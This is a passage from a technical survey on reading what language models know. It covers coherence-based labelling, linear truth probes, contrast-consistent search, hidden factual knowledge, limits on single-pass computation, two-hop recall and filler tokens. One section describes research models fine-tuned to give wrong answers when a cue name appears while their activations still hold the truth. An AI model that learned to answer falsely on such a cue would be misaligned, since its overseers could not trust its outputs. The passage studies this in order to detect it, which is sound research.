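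*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, connects the method with description length by defining coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours. The most coherent behaviours are therefore those that take the fewest bits to describe to someone who has the pretrained model. If the model predicts each of 1,000 labels with 97 per cent confidence, the whole set takes about 44 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for an arbitrary labelling. The paper argues that this preference for short descriptions can make up for a shortage of supervision, and that a pretrained language model is the best available basis for it. Coherence narrows the candidates to labellings the model considers likely, and a few given labels select among them.

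A model that already has the right concept may need no more supervision than that. Results with Claude 4 Sonnet, then a leading model from the AI company Anthropic, offer evidence about other cases. Wen and colleagues trained reward models on 5,000 comparisons, labelled either by ICM or with high-quality human labels, and with Sonnet the human labels did better on average. On two difficult test sets, one of them mathematical, most reward models scored close to chance, but Sonnet with human labels reached 66 per cent. A chatbot trained with the ICM reward model matched its human-supervised counterpart overall, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the limits of what the model could already do, which no unsupervised method can exceed.

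ICM uses extra computation, between two and four rounds for each label, and Wen and colleagues call it a form of inference-time scaling. This computation goes into comparing labels with one another, while the model still gives a direct verdict on each question. In the GSM8K task, the prompt already includes the worked solution, so the model only has to check it. Without that solution, the model would have to derive the answer before it could judge anything, and agreement among its immediate guesses would not replace that derivation.

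## Reading answers from activations with probes

After fine-tuning on weak labels, or on labels that merely agree with one another, people still have to rely on the answers the model gives. A probe reads the answer from the activations instead, so it might recover what the network has computed even when the model writes something else. That depends on what the probe has learned to detect, which a good test score often doesn't show.

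### How a linear probe works

Take a model whose activations at each layer are lists of 4,096 numbers, one list per token. A researcher runs the model on a statement and records one list, h, usually at the last token, because only there has the network processed the whole statement. A linear probe turns h into a probability that the statement is true:

$$p(\text{true}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

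Here w contains one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers, b is a constant, and σ converts the weighted sum into a probability. A sum of 2 gives 88 per cent, and a sum of −2 gives 12 per cent. Training adjusts w and b until true statements in the training set get high probabilities and false ones get low probabilities. The weights w also define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a *truth direction* when it separates true statements from false ones.

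A linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of a thousand statements, including a random one, so a perfect fit to the training set doesn't show that the probe works. It has to be tested on new statements. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect probe, and 0 for a probe that scores every false statement above every true one.

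Success on new statements shows that a weighted sum of the activations can predict the labels, but not that the probe responds to truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of a 32-layer Llama model, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From the fourth layer on, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this form. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0. A probe that responded only to whether the city and the country belong together would behave this way. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers handled both forms.

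A probe's success also does not show that the network uses the information, since a network may compute something that has no effect on its output. Testing whether the network uses it requires changing the activations and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Contrast-consistent search

Training a probe in this way requires labels, which nobody can supply for questions that only the model can answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that needs no labels, called *contrast-consistent search* (CCS). CCS looks for a direction in the activations that fits the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

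The method turns each yes-or-no question into a *contrast pair*. "Are cats mammals?" becomes x⁺, "Are cats mammals? Yes", and x⁻, "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both texts and produces the activations φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). One text is true and the other false, which is the difference the researchers want. But one also ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and a probe could easily pick up on that instead. They remove this unwanted difference by subtracting averages:

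$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+)=\phi(x_i^+)-\mu^+,\qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-)=\phi(x_i^-)-\mu^-$$

The average μ⁺ covers all the texts that end in "Yes", and μ⁻ all those that end in "No". After this normalisation the two groups no longer form separate clusters. A linear probe p then gives each text a probability of being true, and training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions:

$$L_{\text{consistency}}=\big[p(x_i^+)-(1-p(x_i^-))\big]^2,\qquad L_{\text{confidence}}=\min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

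Suppose the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.2. These add up to 1.1 instead of 1, so the consistency loss is 0.01, and the confidence loss is 0.04. A probe that always output 0.5 would be perfectly consistent but would have a confidence loss of 0.25. One that always output 0 would have no confidence loss, but its consistency loss would be 1. After training, the probe's outputs are combined by averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and the answer is yes if the average exceeds one half.

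The losses cannot distinguish truth from falsehood, because a consistent probe that gets every answer backwards has the same loss as one that gets every answer right. Burns and colleagues scored each probe's answers both as given and reversed, then kept the better result, which supplies one bit of outside information per test set. They also sketch a way to choose between the two without labels, using statements joined by "and".

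*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* tested CCS on ten datasets covering tasks such as sentiment, topic and common sense. CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy. Prompting the models directly averaged 62.8 per cent, or 67.2 after the researchers adjusted the threshold so that each answer came up half the time. A probe trained with correct labels averaged 83.7. These averages cover five language models and leave out a sixth, which had trained on most of the test tasks. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt than direct prompting was.

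In another test, the prompt began with questions that had wrong answers. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. A method for ELK needs to produce this kind of result, but most of the other models were just as accurate with the misleading prompt, so the test provides little evidence about them. A prefix with correct answers had much the same effect on UnifiedQA, so its accuracy may have fallen because the format was unfamiliar rather than because it imitated the errors.

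According to Burns and colleagues, CCS requires that the model can evaluate whether the text is true and that it does so while processing the text. A question that takes an hour of reasoning fails the second requirement, even if the model could eventually answer it.

### How many features resemble truth?

Even where both conditions hold, CCS, like ICM, could find popular belief instead of truth. Burns argued that a future language model that knows more than humans would consistently represent only a few *truth-like* features. It would often help such a model to represent whether a statement is true and whether a person would think so, but rarely whether Bill Gates in particular would think so, unless the text concerned him. A search like CCS could therefore list all the candidates by repeatedly looking for consistent features that differ from those already found.

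Choosing among them would then take only a few bits of information. Burns guessed one to three, and thought that even ten, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would make little difference. He also proposed a way to get one of these bits without labels. On questions that no human can answer, the feature for human opinion should be near 50 per cent, while the feature for the model's own belief should be close to 0 or 100 per cent.

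Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, doubt that there would be only a few candidates. Networks can represent a great many features, and any model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people.

By the earlier bit count, choosing among a million candidates takes only 20 bits, so a large number of candidates is not a problem in itself. The difficulty is getting bits that separate the truth from its closest rivals. Burns's confidence test would eliminate cautious human opinion, but it might not eliminate an astrologer's beliefs, since astrologers are confident about many things that nobody can check. The disagreement about the number of candidates therefore matters less than whether unsupervised tests can eliminate confident rivals. Burns acknowledges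 that his proposals for doing so are tentative.

### Finding the most prominent feature

The rivals also need not resemble beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, for any yes-or-no property of the questions, a probe that tracks it can achieve zero CCS loss. For example, let h(q) be 1 if question q has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The consistency loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence loss is min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, since either h or 1 − h is always zero. The probe therefore achieves the lowest possible loss, but its output shows only whether the number of letters is even. A second theorem shows that any CCS probe can be changed to produce any desired classification by replacing p with 1 − p on every question where the probe and the classification disagree. With a slightly corrected version of the loss,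 this change leaves the loss the same.

The theorems show that the losses give no reason to expect CCS to find truth in particular. They do not show that CCS will find the probes they describe, because these may not be expressible as linear probes and training may favour others. Experiments are therefore needed to determine which feature CCS finds.

Farquhar and colleagues ran several experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. In one, the task was to tell whether film reviews were positive, and they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance for every unsupervised method. Simple clustering and many of the CCS probes identified the added word instead, some of the probes with 100 per cent accuracy. In a less artificial version, the prompt mentioned that Alice thought the review positive or negative, again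 at random, and the methods predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have been detecting only whether Alice's word matched the answer at the end of the prompt.

In a third experiment, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and earlier examples in the prompt showed that Alice dislikes capitalism and always answers wrongly when the topic is a company. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, predicted her wrong answer. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right topic.

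Probes trained with correct labels worked well throughout, so the activations still held the answers. The unsupervised methods missed them because something else was more prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the normalisation step removes the most salient difference within the pairs, and that CCS relies on the implicit assumption that the next most salient one is knowledge.

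The consistency rule may contribute little. Burns and colleagues also tried a method that takes the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. Its accuracy was 70.1 per cent, against 71.2 for CCS. This method does not use the consistency rule, yet Farquhar and colleagues found that its predictions agreed with those of CCS more often than its accuracy alone would explain.

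### Models that answer wrongly on cue

Training probes on labeled easy questions might work better. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues tested this on models they had fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a particular wrong rule when it contained Bob. In addition problems, Bob accepts a result only if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one. When the question is whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word like "not". They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve such tasks, producing 96 quirky models.

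The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts alone and applied them to Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to track either. The simple scenes in the SmartVault example are ambiguous in the same way. On Bob's prompts, probes in the middle layers usually still tracked the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. The best method, a linear probe trained on contrast pairs with correct labels, recovered 89 per cent of the AUROC gap between untruthful and truthful prompts.

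A harder test trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and evaluated them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe trained on Bob's own labels set the lower reference point, an AUROC of 0.53, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts set the upper, 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, which covers 75 per cent of the gap between them.

Some of this success may come from the design of the tasks, because a model can't follow Bob's rule for addition without first computing the true sum, so the correct answer has to appear somewhere in the network. But Bob's rule about negation words requires no understanding of the two sentences, and the same probing method still recovered 86 per cent of the gap there. The network apparently still computed the correct answer, even though Bob's rule didn't require it. This may be because the fine-tuning changed the models only slightly.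 When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, average recovery for this method fell from 76 to 69 per cent on the models they compared.

CCS did worse. It recovered 54 per cent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions and 15 per cent when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. The added questions lowered its performance, even though an unsupervised method should benefit from questions that nobody can label.

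Mallen and colleagues therefore give good evidence that a probe trained on labels for easy questions can find answers to harder ones, at least where the network computes both in the same way. In the addition task, the hard questions have larger numbers. The upper reference point is also a probe's score after a single pass, so the 75 per cent, like a PGR measured against direct answers, leaves out anything the model could derive only through written reasoning.

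### Answers that sampling does not reach

Bob's errors come from deliberate training, but ordinary models may also store more than their answers reveal. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give this idea a precise definition. They measure knowledge of a fact by how well some scoring method S ranks right answers above wrong ones. For a question q with a set A of right answers and a set W of plausible wrong ones, the measure is

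$$K_q=\frac{\text{number of pairs }(a,\tilde a)\text{ with }S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)}{|A|\times|W|}$$

where a is a right answer and ã a wrong one. K is 1 when every right answer outranks every wrong one. An *external* scoring method may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. An *internal* one may also use the activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external one.

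The researchers asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on who married whom, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label released a record. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it had not come up. The external methods scored each answer by the probability of generating it, by that probability adjusted for length, or by the probability of the word "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. The internal method scored answers with a linear probe, trained on other facts, that took the model's activations for the question together with a proposed answer.

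The probe had the highest K for every model and every type of question, on average 40 per cent above the best external method. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama, mainly because Llama did well when asked to verify an answer.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent and "Volvo" about 1 per cent, and it never produced the full name, "Volvo Buses". When asked to verify the proposed answers, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score. The probe ranked both correct names above all four wrong ones.

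For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. Yet for 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. An answer with a probability of 0.3 per cent per sample has only a 5 per cent chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples, so these answers probably had even lower probabilities. An answer with a probability of one in a million would need about 700,000 samples to have an even chance of appearing at least once.

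These are stored answers. Nobody can deduce who married whom from general principles, and the probe was trained on other people's marriages. Apart from hints in the names themselves, the information that separated the right name from the wrong ones had to come from the model's weights. Luck is an unlikely explanation. The probe succeeded on about one in six of the questions that the model always got wrong. A random ranking would do as well only if each question had about five wrong candidates, and a thousand samples on an obscure marriage probably contain many more. Partial knowledge is harder to rule out, because a model that stored only a person's country and century could still reject most of the wrong names.

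The effect on accuracy shows how much of this knowledge stays out of reach:

| How the answer is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model's single most likely continuation | 21.2% |
| Most frequent of 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Highest-scoring sample according to the probe | 23.7% |
| The same, with the right answer added if missing | 32.0% |

More sampling helps only when the right answer turns up among the samples. For the last row, Gekhman and colleagues had to supply the right answer themselves, which nobody could do for an open question. In the terms used here, the answers are recallable in a limited sense, because the knowledge appears in the activations only when someone proposes the right name. Proposing the right answer is easy when the question is which of two treatments works better, but it may be the whole problem when the question asks for the name of an unknown compound.

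The pattern seems to hold for frontier models too. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* tests both whether models such as Gemini 3 and GPT-5 encode a fact and whether they can recall it unaided. It finds that many of their factual errors come from failed recall rather than missing knowledge.

### Does the probe find the answer or work it out?

All these results assume that the probe reads something the network has computed. Keeping the probe simple makes it less likely that the probe does the computing itself, but even a simple probe can memorise. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For a task such as naming the part of speech of each word, they build a *control task* in which every word in the vocabulary gets a fixed random label. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only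 by memorising which word has which label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If the two accuracies are close, success on the real task is little evidence of what the activations encode.

To build a control task for truth, one could toss a coin to label each city "true" or "false" and apply that label to every sentence about the city. A probe that scored 95 per cent on the real truth labels and 60 per cent on the control task would have a selectivity of 35 points, the difference between the two scores. Control tasks matter most when the same items appear in training and testing. In *Inside-Out* the test facts were new, so memorising the training facts would not have helped.

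Elena Voita and Ivan Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures the effort needed to extract an answer. For example, a sender might have to transmit 1,000 true-or-false labels to a receiver when both have the activations. The sender transmits the first few labels at one bit each. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to encode the next batch, in which a label takes −log₂ p bits if the probe gave it probability p. They retrain after each batch. If the answer is easy to read from the activations, the probe learns it from a few dozen labels and the rest take almost no bits, for a total of perhaps 100. If the probe has to piece the answer together, it may need most of the labels to become just as accurate, for a total of perhaps 600 bits, a difference that final accuracy alone would not show.

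One can sometimes show that a linear probe could not have computed the answer itself. In their arithmetic tasks, Poulis and colleagues used equations like "37 + 15 = 52" and made false versions by changing the result by up to 10 in either direction. If the activations held only the sizes of the three numbers, a weighted sum could give the difference between the stated result and the correct one. But the true equations would lie between those whose results are too low and those whose results are too high, so a single threshold could not separate them from both. If a linear probe succeeds anyway, the network must have done at least part of the comparison.

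### Truth probes on harder questions

Probes succeed on equations with one operation, but only in later layers than for simple facts. They soon fail as operations are added. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on equations with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", and its AUROC was below 0.65 on equations with three. When the prompt asked the model whether the equation was correct, even a probe trained on three-operation equations reached only 0.59 on new three-operation equations.

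A similar limit appears with factual questions that require counting. The statement "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" caused no difficulty, probably because the network can evaluate the two facts separately. On statements listing five cities, a probe trained on such statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on the two-city version reached only 0.57. The model had stored the cities' locations in both cases, but the longer list also required it to count, and the direction that marked truth for simple facts no longer marked it here. Transfer from easy to hard questions worked better in the quirky models, possibly because Mallen and colleagues made their questions harder without adding steps, although their fine-tuning had also trained the models on each task.

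The models in this study had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' written answers, so the models may have been unable to solve some of the harder equations. The harder statements were also longer.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found a comparable limit with a different kind of probe and models of up to 70 billion parameters. Their probes predict whether a model will answer correctly, using only activations from the question. Probes trained on trivia also worked on other kinds of factual questions, where they predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did. They did much worse on mathematical reasoning. One explanation is that activations can show immediately whether a model has stored a fact, whereas the success of a calculation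 depends on steps the model has not yet taken. Trivia probes might also be poorly suited to mathematics.

Failures like these are harder to interpret than successes. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict the correct option in multiple-choice questions before the model had written anything. They used two tests that mainly require knowledge and two that mainly require reasoning. They point out that if a probe does no better than always choosing the most common option, this shows only that this probe could not recover the answer from this prompt at this token. The network may have encoded the answer in a nonlinear form or at an earlier token. The prompt also matters. The two kinds of test normally use different prompts, so Wang and colleagues ran every test with both. Poulis and colleagues found that asking "Is the following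 correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the truth direction without the question.

Probe results can be compared with the model's direct answer. A language model chooses its next token by applying what is essentially a set of linear probes to its final activations, one for each token in its vocabulary. If the model immediately writes the correct option, the answer was linearly readable in the last layer, and a probe that missed it had too little training data or was applied to the wrong activations. If the direct answer and well-trained probes all fail, with several prompts and at several layers, there is much stronger evidence that the answer was not represented. If the model then succeeds after writing out its reasoning, it probably derived the answer along the way, but it may instead have recalled a stored fact because the reasoning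 included a cue that triggered recall.

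## What a model can work out before it writes anything

A direct answer and a good probe can both fail because the network has not computed the answer. Some problems need more sequential steps than a forward pass has, but models also fail at many problems that need only two steps.

### Steps in a single pass

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. In each layer of a transformer, *attention* lets the activations at each token draw on those at earlier tokens, and a *feed-forward* step then transforms the activations at each token separately. Results therefore move up through the layers and forward along the text, but never back down to earlier layers. If a 60-layer network computes a result in layer 50, only the last ten layers can use it directly. The model has to write the result down as a token to get it back to the first layer.

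Counting layers is an awkward way to measure depth, because a layer in one design may do more computation than a layer in another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, instead count the simple operations, on at most two numbers each, that must happen one after another. For example, to form a weighted sum of 4,096 activations, a network can do all the multiplications at the same time, which takes one step. Adding the products takes 12 more, because each round of pairwise addition halves the list. By this count, a pass through Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, takes at most 4,490 sequential steps, and a pass through Gemma 3 27B takes at most 11,662. The larger model has about 27 times as many weights, but its upper bound is only 2.6 times as high.

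Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar measure and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, d activations per token and a text of S tokens:

$$\text{depth}\approx L\cdot\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big)$$

With 60 layers, 8,192 activations per token and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160 steps. Doubling the activations per token adds only 240 steps, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. If the same model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the longest chain of operations can reach about 50 million steps.

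### A thousand shuffles

Suppose a model reads 1,000 instructions for rearranging a row of five cups, such as "swap the first and the fourth", and has to work out the cups' final order. Mathematicians call each rearrangement a *permutation*, and carrying out several in turn is *composing* them. The order of the rearrangements matters, even with just three cups, A, B and C. Swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B.

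The obvious method is to track the cups' positions one instruction at a time. A model that writes down the arrangement after every instruction needs 1,000 trivial steps, and it can continue for as long as it has room to write.

A single pass can't carry out 1,000 steps in sequence, but it can work in parallel. Any two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to a single rearrangement, so the network can merge neighbouring instructions without using any earlier instructions. Five objects have only 120 permutations, so each merger is a lookup in a table with 14,400 entries. Ten rounds of merging reduce 1,000 instructions to one, leaving 500 after the first round, then 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

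If each round takes one layer, ten layers can handle 1,024 instructions but not 1,025. Each additional layer doubles the limit. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves that log₂(k) + 1 layers are enough for a harder version of the task, with k permutations in the prompt and others in the weights, or 11 layers when k = 1,024. A fixed depth therefore limits the number of instructions, but the limit for a 60-layer network would be far more than could fit in any text it could read.

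However, training may not find the pairing method. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to compose permutations. Networks that wrote out steps succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold, while those that did not needed great depth or could not learn the task at all.

Li and colleagues also tested *iterated squaring*, which means squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, and repeating. Pairing doesn't help here. If the fixed number is the 300-digit N from the factoring example, nobody has found a way to do 1,000 squarings in far fewer than 1,000 successive steps without knowing N's factors. Adding 1,000 numbers and keeping the remainder is much easier because the order doesn't matter, so a network can add them in parallel.

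### What complexity theory proves

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, prove a general limit on what a network can compute in a single pass. They assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows to n tokens, and that each number inside the network has a precision of at most the order of log n bits. Every problem that such a network can solve then belongs to TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with n. Each gate can test whether at least k of its inputs are 1.

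The assumption about precision matters, because earlier proofs that allowed infinite precision concluded that transformers could compute anything a computer can. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to precision far beyond what is practical. Li and colleagues instead assume a constant number of bits, as in real hardware, which lowers the limit to AC⁰, a smaller class whose gates cannot count. For long inputs, AC⁰ circuits cannot determine whether most of the bits are ones.

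Complexity theorists widely believe that composing permutations of five objects and solving systems of linear equations both lie outside TC⁰. They have no proof, because nobody has shown that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The impossibility results for transformers depend on such conjectures.

These results also apply only to a model that doesn't read its own output. If it does, what it can compute depends on how much it writes. Li and colleagues prove that a model that writes T steps can compute anything a circuit with T gates can. Merrill and Sabharwal's second paper on the subject, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), gives upper and lower bounds on what such a model can compute, and *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises its result for polynomially many steps.

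| Written steps for an input of n tokens | If n = 1,000 | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Order of log n | about 10 | Perhaps slightly more, but not whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Order of n | about 1,000 | The cup problem, and every other task that needs only a fixed amount of memory |
| Polynomial in n | 1,000,000 for n² | Every problem in P |

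A few written steps therefore add little. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) gives a related result for a single layer that has to apply the same lookup table repeatedly. For a given width and precision, the number of written steps it needs grows at least as fast as the square root of the table's size.

These bounds are less useful for practical judgments than they may seem. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the bounds are asymptotic, so they apply only to sufficiently long inputs, and a transformer may easily solve short instances of the same problem. The bounds also concern solving every instance exactly, including the hardest ones. And if the input has a maximum length, a shallow circuit always exists in principle, because it can look up the answer in an enormous table.

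No theorem places "Is this research plan sound?" or "Does this code contain a backdoor?" in a complexity class. Such a judgment may depend on a long chain of inferences, or on many cues that a network can weigh in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass, since one general form of planning is among the hardest problems in P. That is a reasonable guess about long plans, but it doesn't show how long a plan has to be before a network struggles with it.

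The theorems can also lead readers to overestimate what a model can do in a single pass. They cover what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, but training may not produce those weights. A 60-layer network has more than enough layers to look up two facts in succession, yet models often fail to do it.

### Two facts in succession

To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition" without writing anything first, a model has to identify Stevie Wonder and then retrieve his mother's name. Researchers call this *two-hop* recall, with Stevie Wonder as the *bridge entity*. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reviews early studies in which models identified the bridge entity internally, but the evidence that they then completed the second hop was weaker. One of these studies located the first hop in early layers and the second in later ones. In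 that study, copying activations from a late layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66 per cent of the wrong answers. Apparently the model had often identified the bridge entity too late, when few of the layers that could use it remained. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes further cases in which the bridge entity was present but the later layers did not use it.

Correct answers are harder to interpret, because the complete answer may have appeared in the model's training data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), which first circulated as *The Two-Hop Curse*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. The study shows that two-hop recall can happen within a pass, but that knowing both facts does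 not ensure it. Perhaps real facts are easier to use because they appeared in many contexts during training, while a fact learned in fine-tuning may be available only at one point in the network.

Later models do better, but by less than their other abilities might lead one to expect. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with their reasoning switched off. One set of questions chained facts from Wikidata, as in "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" The researchers first checked that a model could answer every single-fact question in the chain. Three of the largest models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, then answered 37 to 64 per cent of two-fact questions from memory. With four facts or more, they answered at most 12 per cent.

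If each additional fact carried the same risk of failure, a model that scored 64 per cent with two facts would score about 26 per cent with four. The actual decline was steeper, as one would expect if the network had too few layers for the longer chains, though the questions may also get stranger as facts are added.

The same models did far better when the prompt contained the facts, even with invented names and 16 decoy chains. All three answered every two-fact question correctly and at least 94 per cent of the three-fact ones. At six facts, the best score was 29 per cent. When the prompt used real names instead, the models could draw on both the prompt and their memory, and they scored 36 to 71 per cent at six facts. The number of steps a model can complete in one pass therefore depends heavily on where the facts come from.

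How much a model can work out before it writes anything also depends on the task. In another test, the prompt listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, and the model had to name a point exactly two connections away from a given one. The three models were right only 9 to 40 per cent of the time, compared with 99 to 100 per cent when they had to name a direct neighbour. Each point had about three neighbours, so the model had to follow several branches at once and exclude the points it could reach more directly.

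Smaller models have trouble even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models the birth years of three people, linked three more people to them with statements like "X was born in the same year as Y", and asked for the birth year of one of the added people. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat guessing, which would be right a third of the time. Various changes to the architecture and the wording made no difference.

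### Dots and repeated questions

A model can sometimes work out more before it writes anything if the prompt contains extra tokens, even meaningless ones. These *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 50, come between the question and the request for the answer. They add no information, but they give the model more computation, because the network calculates a full set of activations at each one and can use the question in doing so.

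Filler tokens such as dots add no layers, though. The dots are the same whatever the network has computed, so they can't carry results from a late layer back to the first one. The network's depth stays fixed, and the TC⁰ limit still applies. Extra dots therefore help with work the network can do in parallel, but they cannot replace a long sequence of written steps.

In 2023, researchers replaced a commercial model's written reasoning with dots and found no benefit. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, later found that such filler did help stronger models, even without training to use it. According to Brauer and colleagues, he tested models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On questions that chain three facts, adding 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 per cent. He also found that adding filler or repeating the problem helped models do better at mathematics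 when they had to answer immediately.

Brauer and colleagues looked for the same effect in open models, whose activations they could inspect. In one task, the model had to add two remembered facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. In another, it had to work out which city or element the question meant, then find the last letter of its name. In the third, it had to solve a chain of small equations with invented variable names, which no model could have memorised.

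| Task | DeepSeek V3 without → with filler | Kimi K2 without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add two remembered facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Last letter of a name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences did worse. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected, because the model can't use the question while processing tokens that come before it. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model that had to answer without its usual reasoning, improved from 31 to 46 per cent on the equations.

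The researchers also looked at what the network computed at the dots. They used the *logit lens*, which converts activations from a middle layer into a prediction of the next token, as if they came from the last layer. In the two-fact task, the first number was clearest in the first few dots and the second number further on. Their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. In the equation task, the intermediate results appeared in the same order, from lower to higher layers, as they did without filler. The main difference was that they now extended across the dots. When DeepSeek wrote out its reasoning instead, each result appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues caution that this comparison rests on a figure showing averages for a single task, but it fits the idea that filler gives a single pass more positions to compute at without making it deeper.

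Other experiments show that the benefit is fragile. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that filler made of words, such as names of animals or fruits, reduced accuracy on multiplication from 90.6 per cent to almost zero. Much of the drop was probably due to disruption rather than lost ability, because the animal names led the model to abandon the short answer format and produce extremely long outputs. Without examples in the prompt, the model scored zero with or without filler. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), extra spaces, full stops and similar tokens improved accuracy on multiple-choice tests by up to 12 percentage points. Smaller models tended to gain most, and the best type and number of tokens varied by model.

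Repeating the question is more dependable. A token can draw only on what precedes it, so the network processes the start of a question without information from the end. When the question is repeated, every token in the second copy can draw on the whole first copy. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested this on Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models that were not using reasoning. Repetition won 47 of 70 comparisons and lost none. It made little or no difference when the models were allowed to reason, and the paper notes that reasoning models often learn to repeat parts of the request anyway.

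### What no layer has computed

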